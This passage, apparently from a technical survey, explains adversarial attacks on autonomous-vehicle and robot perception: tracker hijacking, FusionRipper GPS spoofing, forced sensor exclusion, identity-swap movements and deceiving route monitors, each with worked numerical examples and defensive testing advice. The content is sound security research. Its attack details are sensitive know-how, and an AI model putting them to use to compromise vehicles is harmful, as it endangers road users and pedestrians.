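The median tolerates two false sources, but a single failure can affect more than two. A malicious update from supplier A affects three sources, and an error in the sensor clock affects four, so either could control the result. Corrupting either bus, or both radars, affects only two sources, which the median can tolerate.

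If the engineers buy the camera from another supplier and divide the four sensors equally between two independent clocks, no single failure in the table affects more than two sources. But if both clocks get their time from satellites, false satellite signals could affect all five.

The false values within a group have to be consistent with each other. Testers can choose an error c, calculate Hc, and apply as much of it as the group allows. Independent random errors would leave large residuals and make the system look safer than it is. For sensors such as cameras and LiDARs, some false objects should lie in line with real ones, because tests that placed false points elsewhere would have missed the frustum attack.

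The main result to record is the smallest number of groups of sources that must fail together to change the car's decision without triggering an alarm. Twenty sources give 1,350 combinations of up to three sources, but ten groups give only 55 combinations of one or two groups. Comparison runs that corrupt the same number of sources at random show whether the grouping matters. Correlated errors in ordinary driving can help identify groups, but two sensors whose everyday errors are unrelated may still share a network that an adversary can control.

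Copied reports and invented names need separate tests. In one, testers send a single report along two, three and five paths and check that its weight and claimed accuracy don't increase. In the other, they have one transmitter send under more and more invented names until the decision changes, then repeat the test with more honest vehicles on the road. If the number of names needed rises in step with the number of honest vehicles, the system is probably counting names instead of independent sources.

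## Wrongly matched reports and discredited sensors

Besides creating false agreement, an adversary can break a true relationship. The system may then assign an accurate report to the wrong object, give an uncompromised sensor too little weight, or switch to a weaker fallback, even when most of the reports it receives are correct.

### How a tracker matches reports to objects

A tracker keeps a *track* for each object, which is a running estimate of its position and velocity. With each new camera frame or radar scan, the tracker goes through these steps:

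1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, usually with a Kalman filter.
2. It measures the distance between every prediction and every report. Camera trackers often measure how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap instead.
3. It rules out any pair that is farther apart than the gate.
4. It chooses the pairs with the lowest total distance, using each report and each track at most once.
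5. It corrects each matched track. It starts a new track if an unmatched object keeps reappearing, and drops a track that has gone unmatched for too long.

The last step keeps brief detection errors out of the world model. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting for a 30-frame-per-second camera, in which the tracker starts a track after six frames of steady detection and drops it after 60 frames without a match.

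Suppose two pedestrians stand at 0 m and 3 m, where the tracker predicts them, and the tracker uses a 2 m gate. An adversary suppresses the second pedestrian's report and moves the first pedestrian's report to 1.6 m. That report is 1.6 m from the first track and 1.4 m from the second, so the tracker assigns it to the second. The first track receives no report, even though the camera detected the first pedestrian. If this continues for 60 frames, the tracker drops the first track.

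Moving the report alone wouldn't be enough. If the second pedestrian's report stayed at 3 m, the correct pairs would have a total distance of 1.6 m, and the gate would rule out the swapped pairs because one report would be 3 m from its track.

### Hijacking a track

Hiding an object from the detector has little effect at first, because the object's track survives for 60 frames. Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack would need to succeed on more than 98% of frames to remove the track. This may understate the difficulty, because if frames were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would succeed on 60 frames in a row only 36% of the time.

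Jia and colleagues proposed *tracker hijacking*, which gives the track a false velocity. A patch on a car makes the detector report the car's bounding box slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches this false box to the car's track and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the false boxes stop, the track's predicted position may be too far from the car for the true box to match.

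Suppose a tracker updates ten times a second and has a 2 m gate. Each update adds half the difference between the report and the prediction to the predicted position, and a fifth of it to the velocity, measured in metres per frame. The tracked car is at 0 m and isn't moving sideways. A false report at 1.9 m changes the position estimate to 0.95 m and the velocity to 0.38 m per frame, so the next prediction is 1.33 m. If the attack stopped here, the true report would fall within the gate and the track would recover. A second false report, 1.9 m beyond the new prediction, moves the following prediction to 3.04 m. The true report at 0 m then falls outside the gate, and the track moves away at 7.6 m/s.

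A limit on sideways speed could catch this attack, but an adversary could make the track move more slowly by using smaller errors over more frames. If each false report were 0.8 m beyond the prediction, the attack would take three frames and the track would move at 4.8 m/s.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 recorded driving clips and found that it needed two to three altered frames on average. With three altered frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single altered frame was enough in 30% of cases at one common filter setting and 50% at another.

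The effect can outlast the altered frames because tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey. If a parked car's track drifts into the road, the false track can last for two seconds, which may be long enough to cause an emergency stop. If the track of a car ahead drifts out of the lane, the tracker needs only 0.2 seconds to start a new track for it. In the earlier braking example, three altered frames and the wait for a new track would take 0.3 seconds. The car would travel 6 m in that time, one metre more than its margin, and hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

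### Printed patches and misleading movements

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a physical version of the attack in *ControlLoc*. On recorded data, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases across four detectors and four trackers, and successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. When they repeated Jia and colleagues' method, it succeeded in only 8% of cases with one detector and 25% with the others.

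The two sets of results probably differ because the near-100% rate that Jia and colleagues report applies when the patch has already fooled the detector in three frames, while the later tests include failures to produce the false box at all. The older patch often removed the true box without putting another in the right place, or had no significant effect.

Ma and colleagues then put printed patches on a real car and recorded 40 videos in two lighting conditions. The attack succeeded against Apollo's detector and tracker in 77.5% of the videos, and the tracker worked normally without the patch. In a driving simulator, the false tracks caused unnecessary emergency stops in 91% of the runs designed to cause them, and collisions in 71% of the runs designed to cause collisions. But the experimenters fed the track positions from the videos directly into the simulator, so these runs show how the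 driving software responds to a hijacked track, not how often a patch would hijack one at the simulated speeds. The attacker needed a copy of the detector but not of the tracker.

An adversary can also make a tracker swap two identities without causing any false detections. Suppose the tracker matches detections to tracks by minimising the sum of the squared distances between predicted and detected positions. It predicts that a pedestrian will be at 10 m and that the adversary, who has been approaching quickly from behind, will be at 11 m. The pedestrian is at 10 m as predicted, but the adversary has stopped at 9 m. The correct pairs give a total of 0² + 2² = 4, while the swapped pairs give 1² + 1² = 2, so the tracker swaps the two identities.

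*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested such movements on six camera trackers. In simulation, a computer-controlled attacker with full knowledge of one tracker made it swap identities in every run. Paths calculated for that tracker also worked on the other five in 45–93% of runs. Without an attack, the trackers confused people on crossing paths in 0–16% of runs.

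People who tried simplified versions of the movements were less successful, with a best rate of 45% against a tracker that made the same mistake 14–20% of the time without an attack. Every attempt against another tracker, StrongSORT, failed in five of the six real-world settings, but 77–85% of simulated attacks on it succeeded. The simulated attackers moved more precisely and looked identical to their targets, so the real-world result doesn't show that StrongSORT would withstand an attack by a capable robot.

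If a tracker swaps two pedestrians' identities, it can give someone walking beside the road the movement history of someone crossing it, which may make a car stop. Checking the images for tampering wouldn't help, because every detection is correct. Comparing people's appearance helped some trackers when the two people wore different clothes. The real-world tests used recorded video, so they didn't measure how a car would respond.

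*PapMOT* (2025) attacks trackers with physical patches in pedestrian scenes, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks trackers that carry a learned description of each object from frame to frame.

### How a weaker LiDAR makes a GNSS error larger

An adversary can change the influence of a source without changing any of its reported positions. With the inverse-variance weighting described earlier, two sources combine as follows:

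estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the reported positions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 m for GNSS and 0.2 m for LiDAR localization, which matches laser scans to a map. Their weights are 1 and 25, so GNSS gets 1/26 of the total weight, and a 10 m GNSS error moves the estimate by 0.38 m. If the LiDAR's standard deviation rises to 2 m, its weight falls to 0.25, and the same GNSS error moves the estimate by 8 m.

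The table is based on a gate that rejects the GNSS position if it differs from the LiDAR position by more than three standard deviations. This gate would reject a 10 m error in both cases, but it accepts larger differences when the LiDAR gets worse.

| LiDAR standard deviation | GNSS share of the weight | Largest GNSS error accepted | Resulting error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3.8% | 3.1 m | 0.12 m |
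| 2 m | 80% | 6.7 m | 5.4 m |

Rain, fog or an outdated map may make the LiDAR less accurate, so the adversary may only have to wait. The system correctly estimates that the LiDAR has become less accurate and shifts weight from it to GNSS. If the system missed the change, GNSS would keep its small share, but a LiDAR error could do more damage.

The harm can continue after the LiDAR recovers. Suppose a 6 m GNSS error passes the looser gate and moves the estimate by 4.8 m, and the filter calculates a variance of 0.8 m² for this estimate. When the LiDAR's standard deviation returns to 0.2 m, the gate for its next reading is 3 × √(0.8 + 0.04), or about 2.7 m. The filter rejects the LiDAR's correct reading because it is 4.8 m from the estimate. The next GNSS reading, still 6 m off, passes because it is 1.2 m from the estimate.

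### FusionRipper

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this kind of takeover in the localization software of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The software uses a Kalman filter with a gate to combine GPS, LiDAR localization and inertial sensors. Many engineers had expected such a combination to resist false GPS signals, and it usually did.

The researchers searched a recorded drive for the largest sideways error that false GPS positions could cause within ten seconds. In 71% of the ten-second periods, the error stayed below 0.5 m. But in 14%, it exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially, because the filter had started to reject the LiDAR positions. The exponential growth mostly began when the filter's estimate or the LiDAR position was unusually uncertain. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, no error exceeded 0.076 m.

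An attacker in a following vehicle can't measure this uncertainty directly, so the FusionRipper attack starts with a small false GPS offset while the attacker watches the victim car's position in its lane. If the car drifts noticeably, the filter is probably relying heavily on GPS, and the attacker quickly increases the offset. As with the yacht, correcting for the false offset moves the car the opposite way.

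Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recorded drives. They counted an attack as successful if the sideways error was large enough to take the car off the road (about 0.9 m on local roads) or into the oncoming lane (about 2.4 m). Using the best settings for each drive, the attack succeeded within two minutes from at least 97% of starting points for the off-road goal and 91% for the oncoming-lane goal. Successful attacks took under 30 seconds on average.

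On one drive, the full two-stage attack took the car off the road from 98% of starting points. Either stage alone did so from at most 14.1%, and random GPS errors did so from 3.7%.

The researchers got the highest rates by choosing settings after trying many on the same drive. When they chose settings on four drives and tested them on a fifth, the average rates were 84% and 81%. The starting points also came from only six drives, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate trips. However, five of the drives had no suitable LiDAR map, so the researchers used perfect LiDAR positions for them, which should have made the attack harder.

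In simulation, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a barrier or a traffic sign, but the researchers didn't attack a real vehicle. Apollo's fusion program was also the only production-grade one they could obtain, so the rates may not apply to other companies' cars or to later software.

Some of the same researchers later proposed a defence called LD3 in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023). LD3 compares the fused position with the lane markings that a camera detects. If the two disagree, the car stops in its lane. While the car is stopping, the system gives less weight to whichever source would steer it farther sideways.

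On recorded drives, LD3 detected every attack without a false alarm, and the car always stopped within its lane. It also worked in a physical test on a vehicle-sized chassis. Lane markings are missing at many junctions, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal in such places. LD3 limited the damage from an attacker who knew how it worked, and it withstood a published attack on lane detection. The team did not consider an adversary who attacks localization and lane detection together. The set of drives was also too limited to establish how often a large fleet would stop needlessly.

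### How an adversary can get an honest sensor excluded

A fault detector compares a sensor with a reference, such as the filter's prediction, and excludes the sensor if the two keep disagreeing. Disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. An adversary can get a working sensor excluded by falsifying the reference, as FusionRipper does, or by disturbing the sensor just long enough to trigger the detector.

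The rule for readmitting a sensor determines how much an adversary gains by getting it excluded. Suppose a LiDAR provides five position readings a second, and the fault detector excludes it for 30 seconds after rejecting five readings in a row. One second of interference then removes the LiDAR for 30 seconds. An adversary who repeats this each time the LiDAR returns could keep it excluded almost continuously.

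The system could instead readmit a sensor as soon as it agrees with an independent source again. The shifted estimate can't serve as that source, because an accurate sensor would keep disagreeing with it. The system should also record the original problem as a disagreement between two sources and reduce its confidence in both until other evidence shows which one is wrong.

Jamming can force a system onto a fallback without any false data. Xu, Han and colleagues left jamming out of their survey of spoofing partly because it is crude and usually easy to detect. But detecting the jamming doesn't prevent this attack, because detection triggers the switch to the fallback. If an adversary jams the LiDAR in the localization example, GNSS has no competing position source, and a gradual 10 m GNSS error can move the estimate by the full 10 m.

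The adversary can also jam whichever source has the fallback that is easiest to attack or drifts fastest. A drone that loses GNSS and relies on inertial sensors with the 0.01 m/s² error described earlier will be 18 m off after a minute. The adversary can also use a defence to force a fallback. The LiDAR check by Nagata and colleagues switches to inertial sensors when the two disagree, so an obvious LiDAR attack can trigger the switch.

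Pajic describes a drone defence called MARS that makes such a switch. When it detects an attack on the inertial sensors, it changes to an estimator that is less accurate but more resistant to the attack. It then brings the drone back under control in stages, including emergency braking and near-hovering. In one demonstration, the attack came in half-second pulses every two seconds, and MARS repeatedly detected it and recovered. The drone also has a GNSS sensor, so testers should also check what happens if an adversary forces the switch and then spoofs GNSS.

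### Voting, gradual trust and a safe stop

A system can respond to disagreement among its sources by taking a vote, gradually changing how much it trusts each source, or stopping. Suppose a car has three equally accurate estimates of its sideways position, and one becomes wrong by 3 m while the other two stay correct. In the table's gradual-trust case, each source starts with a trust of 0.9 and the system uses a trust-weighted average.

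| Response | All three sources are available | The adversary first jams an honest source |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by middle value | No error | The two remaining sources disagree, with no majority |
| Gradual trust | A 1 m error, which falls to 0.16 m when trust in the false source reaches 0.1 | A 1.5 m error, with no third source to show which one is false |
| Safe stop | The car stops although two sources are correct | The car stops, if it can still find a safe place |

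Voting works immediately but needs enough independent sources. Gradual trust draws on each source's earlier behaviour, so if trust in the false source has already fallen to 0.1 before the jamming starts, the error is only 0.3 m. But at the start of a new attack the error is 1 m, which is enough to take the car off a local road by the measure in *Drift with Devil*. Pajic's slides propose that low trust in a track should prompt further investigation and could influence the planned movement, which would let the car slow down before it decides which source is wrong.

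A safe stop limits how far a false position can take the car, but it also lets an adversary stop the car at will. Shen and colleagues noted in 2020 that even perfect detection of FusionRipper would still allow this denial of service. The car might stop in a motorway lane because it can no longer locate the hard shoulder. An adversary who only wants to block a road does not need to hide the attack, and one transmitter may affect every vehicle in range.

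The three responses work better together. The car can use a vote while it has at least three independent sources, then slow down when only two are left. At the braking rate used earlier, slowing from 20 to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 40 m to 10 m. If the two remaining sources disagree, the car can stop sooner, but it still needs a reliable local reference, such as lane markings, to choose where to stop.

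### Testing matches, weights and fallbacks

A test that falsifies GNSS while the LiDAR works perfectly would miss most of the danger in the localization example. Testers should first remove or degrade an accurate source, then alter another. Order matters because jamming the LiDAR and then falsifying GNSS tests a different fallback from jamming GNSS and then falsifying the LiDAR. Five sources give 20 ordered pairs, so testers can start with those where the second source gains the most weight when the first weakens.

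The degradation should include realistic noise and several levels of severity. Apollo's fusion would have looked almost immune in a simulator with perfect sensors, since the largest error in the noise-free drive was 0.076 m. Testers should also vary the time between the two changes. Starting an attack while the unattacked source is returning could show whether the filter rejects that source just as it becomes accurate again.

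Tracker tests need objects that pass close together, because a false match requires another track within the gate. They also need control runs with the same crossings but no attack, because some trackers swapped identities in up to 20% of Wang and colleagues' real-world control runs. Testers should count altered frames separately from frames in which the track stays wrong, so that an attack that alters three frames but makes the track wrong for two seconds isn't mistaken for a brief detection error.

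For each report, the log should record the possible matches, their distances, the chosen track and the size of the gate. For each source, it should record the claimed variance, the weight or trust score, and any exclusion or readmission. It should also record the time and cause of each mode change. In the Apollo study, logged test values showed that the filter had rejected the LiDAR, which could not have been determined from the final position error alone.

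## When an altered input changes the decision

An adversary can falsify a report, its time, its location or its relationship to other reports without changing the system's action. Software often changes its action only when an estimate crosses a threshold, and later readings may correct a false estimate before it crosses. The effect of a false input therefore depends on how close the system is to making a different choice.

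### The decision margin

The *decision margin* is the smallest change in the world model that alters the chosen action. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake when its estimated range to a stopped lorry falls to 45 m. The table shows the margin at this speed for several true ranges, and the effect of a 10 m error in each direction.

| True range | Correct action | Error needed to change it | Effect of a range 10 m too long | Effect of a range 10 m too short |
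|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Keep driving | 55 m too short | None | None |
| 50 m | Keep driving | 5 m too short | None | Brakes early |
| 45 m | Brake | Any overestimate | Fails to brake | None |
| 40 m | Brake | More than 5 m too long | Fails to brake | None |
| 30 m | Brake | More than 15 m too long | None | None |

A 10 m overestimate changes the decision only while the car is between 45 m and 35 m from the lorry, a distance it covers in half a second. Even then, the changed decision may do no harm. The car needs 40 m to stop, so if the error delays braking until 42 m, the car still stops 2 m short.

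The margin also depends on which estimates the adversary can change. Suppose the software sets its braking threshold at v²/10 + 5 metres, where v is its estimated speed in m/s. At 20 m/s, the threshold is 45 m. When the car is 40 m from the lorry, the adversary can prevent braking by making the range estimate just over 5 m too high or the speed estimate 1.3 m/s too low. If the adversary can falsify both, errors of 2.5 m and 0.7 m/s are enough.

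Engineers should compare these errors with the sensors' ordinary errors. If those are typically 1 m for range and 0.5 m/s for speed, the 5 m error is five times the usual size and the 1.3 m/s error is 2.6 times. A gate at three standard deviations would probably reject the range error and accept the speed error, so a margin measured only in metres would make this car look safer than it is.

For continuous actions such as steering, almost any error changes the action slightly, so the useful margin is the smallest error with an effect that matters, such as the vehicle leaving its lane.

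### Why fooling the detector may not be enough

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish failures of a learned model, such as a wrong label, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle violates its functional or safety requirements. Missing a stop sign is a model failure that becomes a system-level failure if the car drives past the stop line.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether the first kind of failure leads to the second. They tested three published attacks that use adversarial patterns to hide stop signs from four detectors, in five combinations. They printed full-size signs, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

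They then put these detection rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60% of its detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The simulated car drove each combination ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

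The car never crossed the stop line, although the attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, and the best one reached 71.2%. The tracker always picked up the stop sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. For example, one attack cut the YOLO v3 detector's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20–25 m. But a car at 30 mph needs only about 15 m to brake, and at 15–20 m the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames.

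The 71.2% figure is also too high as a measure of the best attack's effect on its detector. It matches the share of frames in which the detector missed the altered sign, averaged over the nine distance ranges. In five of those ranges, all beyond 20 m, the detector never found an ordinary stop sign either. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the ordinary sign was 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

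However, the simulation may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. Random drops rarely hide a sign for long. At a 60% miss rate, ten frames in a row all miss the sign only 0.6% of the time. Real misses tend to cluster because successive frames look alike. For each combination, thirty runs without a violation are also compatible with a violation rate of up to about 10%.

The attacks failed partly because their designers hadn't considered how the whole car works. Wang and colleagues redesigned them to account for the sign's apparent size at each distance, the car's braking and the rest of the driving software. They report that this raised the violation rate by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the original attacks caused no violations. The original result shows that an attack's success against a detector is a poor predictor of a crash, but it doesn't show that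 the car could resist an attack planned around its braking distance.

### Following an error through the system

The 2025 survey of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues traces this kind of failure with a *System Error Propagation Graph*. Its nodes represent physical attacks, errors in parts of the system, and consequences such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. For example, a false LiDAR object may become a false object in the world model only if LiDAR data dominates when the system combines data from its sensors.

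The graph rates each error as low, medium or high on three properties.

| Rating | Precision | Continuity | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The adversary can't control the error | It affects one frame | It is invisible or looks like an ordinary fault |
| Medium | The adversary can aim it, with considerable uncertainty | It affects several frames, but not consistently | It is noticeable but has limited impact |
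| High | The adversary controls it reliably | It affects every frame | It is larger than ordinary faults |

Ratings can change along a path. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity, but a tracker can raise that rating to high by filling the gaps between detections. A separate rating records how close the false object appears to the vehicle, because an object must seem close to cause hard braking or a collision.

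The survey's main example is a laser attack that creates a false car ahead. On the direct path, the false car appears just in front of the vehicle and triggers the brakes. A nearby object should produce a dense set of LiDAR points, so creating a false car less than 5 m away is still difficult against modern sensors. On the indirect path, the false car appears farther away and moves. The tracker follows it, the prediction software extends its movement into the vehicle's lane, and the planner brakes hard. The attacker must create false points over many frames, but doesn't have to place them at close range.

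The details of real driving software can prevent an altered input from changing the decision. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo uses its learned prediction model only when an object is close and the road lacks clear lane markings. Apollo may also make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work when the prediction model is tested alone but fail on the full Apollo system.

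The graph doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed, or the probabilities for individual links needed to calculate it. If a path had four independent links that each held 80% of the time, the whole path would hold only 41% of the time. Fifteen specialists each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated their graph correct or largely correct on each measure of correctness, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty.

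The survey also lists 12 attack paths as under-explored. Some combine attacks on two sensors, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, to overcome sensor fusion. Others place false objects beside the road to make an overcautious planner stop, or chain several attacks to keep a car stuck at a junction.

Zhang and colleagues tried three of the paths on recorded driving data:

- They switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car's predicted path disappeared.
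- They delayed the LiDAR by one second, and the detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
- They shifted the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than 1 m, and the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

These cases were illustrative, so they don't show how often each path works. They also don't show whether the errors would have caused a crash, because the recordings didn't change in response to the vehicle's actions.

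### Absorbed errors and chosen moments

Filtering removes many brief errors. The earlier filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of each innovation. If one reading is 2 m too long, the estimate moves by 0.4 m, and after five correct readings the error falls to 0.13 m. But if every reading is 2 m too long, the estimate is off by 1.8 m after ten readings and stays wrong.

Feedback can also make up for a late decision. If the false range delays braking until the car is 35 m from the lorry, the car must decelerate at 5.7 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² to stop in time. A car that can brake at 7 m/s² and responds to later correct readings can still avoid the collision. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², the same error causes a crash.

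These protections work best against errors that occur at random times. Suppose an attack lengthens the range by 10 m for half a second, and the car can't brake harder than 5 m/s². The false readings have to cover the whole time the car takes to travel from 45 m to 40 m, so the attack must start in the last quarter-second before the car reaches 45 m. During a ten-minute drive with one such encounter, an attack at a random time has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of starting in that interval, but an adversary standing near the lorry can watch the car approach and time the attack.

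Similarly, random GPS errors rarely took the car off the road in the FusionRipper tests, but an attack that waited until the car seemed to be relying on GPS did so more often.

An adversary can't see the world model, however, and may not know the braking threshold. Starting the attack early and continuing it for longer makes precise timing less important but gives the system more chances to detect it. The adversary can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Attacks that fail to change any decision are therefore worth recording and investigating.

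The defender can also use the decision margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a vehicle assess risk as it drives and use more of its defences when the risk is high. For instance, the car could cross-check its range estimate with a slower but more reliable method when the estimate is between 35 and 60 m, and skip that check at 100 m.

### Making a forbidden route look permitted

Some attacks work only if a whole sequence of reports is convincing. *Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary* (Rahmani, Ahadi and Fu, 2024) describes an intruder who walks through a building with sensors in its rooms and doorways. A monitoring system uses the sequence of sensor events to decide whether the person followed a permitted route. The intruder wants to take a forbidden route without triggering an alarm.

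The first example uses the floor plan of Germany's Green Vault museum, where thieves stole jewels in 2019. Each room has a sensor that registers when someone enters and leaves. An intruder who swaps three pairs of sensors can walk a forbidden route while the system receives the events that a permitted route would produce.

The intruder has to make all the alterations before setting out and can't adjust them on the way. If r is a route, O(r) is the sequence of events it normally produces and O_A(r) is the sequence after the alterations, the deception works if

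for every forbidden route r the intruder might take, some permitted route r′ has O_A(r) = O(r′)

To plan this, the intruder must know the layout, which events each sensor produces, which routes the system permits and what each alteration costs. The original sensors must be able to distinguish permitted routes from all others, so the weakness comes entirely from the alterations.

Rahmani and colleagues proved that finding a minimum-cost set of alterations is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty gives little protection to a small building, however. The researchers tested an exact method on a grid of rooms with 14 sensors and 28 possible events, where the system permitted nine routes and the intruder wanted to be able to take either of two others. An ordinary computer took about 40 seconds to set up the problem and find a solution, which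 altered nine events.

A longer version with 18 permitted routes and two forbidden ones had a solution that used 17 alterations. Another version, also with 18 permitted routes but with four forbidden ones, had no solution. Each added forbidden route makes the intruder's task harder because the same alterations have to disguise every forbidden route.

In a smaller example building, sensor placement prevents the deception. The last step of the forbidden route triggers one event, but the last step of every permitted route triggers two at once. The intruder can replace events but not add or remove them, so no alteration can make the sequences match. Designers could create such differences deliberately by overlapping sensors. The analysis doesn't cover an intruder who can suppress events by jamming, which might remove this protection.

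A test walk could also reveal the alterations. If a guard enters a room whose sensor the intruder has swapped, the system registers the guard in the wrong room. The walk would have to include the altered rooms, so the usual patrol route might not be enough.

### Decoy goals and illusory attacks

False sequences can also lead a system to take a harmful action itself. Some systems have a supervisor, which is software that permits or blocks their actions. Rahmani and colleagues cite work by Meira-Góes and colleagues on attackers who insert, delete or edit readings so that the supervisor lets the system enter an unsafe state. The same researchers developed a way to design supervisors that prevent this.

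An adversary can steer a robot to a decoy goal by falsifying its position reports. Suppose a warehouse robot starts 30 m along an aisle and has to reach a shelf at 20 m, but the adversary wants it at 40 m. The adversary subtracts 20 m from every report. The robot receives a starting position of 10 m, so it drives forward until the report reads 20 m and stops at 40 m.

For this attack, the adversary must control the robot's position reports and know its goal. The reported position changes by one metre for every metre the robot travels, so a filter that compares successive readings would not detect the error. The robot could detect it only by checking the reports against its starting position, if it knows where it started.

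An attack is *illusory* if its false observations fit the dynamics the system expects. In the strictest form, every sequence of observations is exactly as likely as it would be without the attack. Suppose the robot starts each shift at one of two chargers, at 10 m or 30 m, with equal probability, and has no other way to tell which. The adversary always makes it appear to start at the other charger, then keeps the same offset for the rest of the trip.

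| True start | Reported positions | Where the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | From 30 m down to 20 m | 0 m |
| 30 m | From 10 m up to 20 m | 40 m |

Without an attack, half the trips produce reports that fall from 30 m to 20 m, and the other half produce reports that rise from 10 m to 20 m. With the attack, the proportions are the same, but the robot always stops 20 m from the shelf. No test that uses only the position reports can detect the attack, however many trips it covers.

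Staying hidden limits where the adversary can send the robot. To send it to 40 m when it starts at 10 m, the adversary would have to report a starting position of −10 m, which is outside the aisle. To send the robot there without any risk of detection, the adversary has to wait for a trip that starts at 30 m.

To carry out a strict illusory attack, the adversary must know how often the robot starts in each place and how its position normally changes after each command. In a uniform aisle, adding a constant offset to the reported position is enough. If the robot moves more slowly on a ramp at one end, the adversary has to report the movement that would have occurred at the false position.

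The watermark described earlier wouldn't expose the constant offset, because the reported position still changes as expected after every command. To detect it, the robot needs information from outside the false sequence, such as a secure record of where it last parked or a camera that reads shelf labels, since one distinctive label would reveal a 20 m error.

### Comparing a program with and without a corrupted sensor

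Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every false value an adversary might send, but it applies only to a model of the system. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) uses models called hybrid programs, which combine the separate steps of a controller with continuous physical movement.

The method uses two variables for each physical quantity, its true value and the value the controller receives. Without an attack, the speed reading equals the true speed. To represent a corrupted speed sensor, the method lets the reading take any value at every step. This covers jumps, ramps and perfectly timed errors without describing how the adversary causes them.

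One of their models is a car that may accelerate only if it could still stop before an obstacle afterwards. With a distance d to the obstacle, a speed v, an acceleration A, a braking rate B and a time ε between decisions, the condition is

2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

Suppose A is 2 m/s², B is 5 m/s² and ε is 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 42.8 m away. If a corrupted sensor reports 10 m/s instead, the limit falls to 11.4 m. The car could then accelerate with an obstacle 20 m ahead, although it needs 40 m to stop.

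Xiang and colleagues call a safe system *robustly safe* if corrupting certain sensors can't make it unsafe. The car with one speed sensor isn't robustly safe, but it would be with three speed sensors and a vote among their readings, provided that the adversary corrupts only one sensor.

Such a proof doesn't show that the original system is safe, so it can be used on systems too complicated for a full safety proof. One example is the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor and contributed to two fatal crashes. Xiang and colleagues modelled only how the software used its two sensors, not the flight dynamics. They report that a version that ignores the sensors when they disagree is robustly safe if an adversary corrupts either one. Their analysis doesn't show whether the aircraft flies safely without those readings.

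The method can also show that a less important sensor has no influence on a critical function. It runs two copies of the model, one with a corrupted sensor, using the same driver decisions and time steps. If the critical values always match, the corrupted sensor can't affect them. In this way, a theorem prover confirmed that a false cabin temperature couldn't change a modelled car's speed or position.

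The proofs depend on idealised assumptions. In a similar model of anti-lock brakes, the vote uses the first wheel-speed sensor if its reading exactly equals either of the others, and otherwise uses the second. Real sensors rarely agree exactly, so if the first and third read 20.0 and 20.1 while a corrupted second sensor reads 10, the vote uses 10. A practical vote needs a tolerance or a median, and the proof would then have to allow for small differences between readings.

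The side-by-side method also assumes that an attack can't change how often the controller runs, so it doesn't cover an attack that slows the controller down.

A comparison can fail even when an attack is harmless, because the method requires the two versions to match exactly. If a false reading makes the car brake 1 m late but it still stops safely, the comparison fails even though both versions are safe. To show that such an error is harmless, engineers need a safety proof that includes the braking and shows that the error stays within the car's physical margin.

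## Designing tests that cover every route

Because a proof applies only to a model of the system, engineers also need to test the system itself. Most of the tests described so far examine only one route each. A car could pass all of them and still crash when an adversary uses two routes at once or attacks at a moment no one tested. A combined test programme has to find such cases with a limited number of runs.

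### Sources, access and decisions

The programme starts by listing every source, including clocks and maps, and what each one depends on. The earlier table on false agreement does this for five sources, listing their suppliers, networks, clocks and physical principles, and shows which sources could fail together.

Testers then state what the adversary can reach and knows. In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attacked a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%, so secrecy gave the model little protection.

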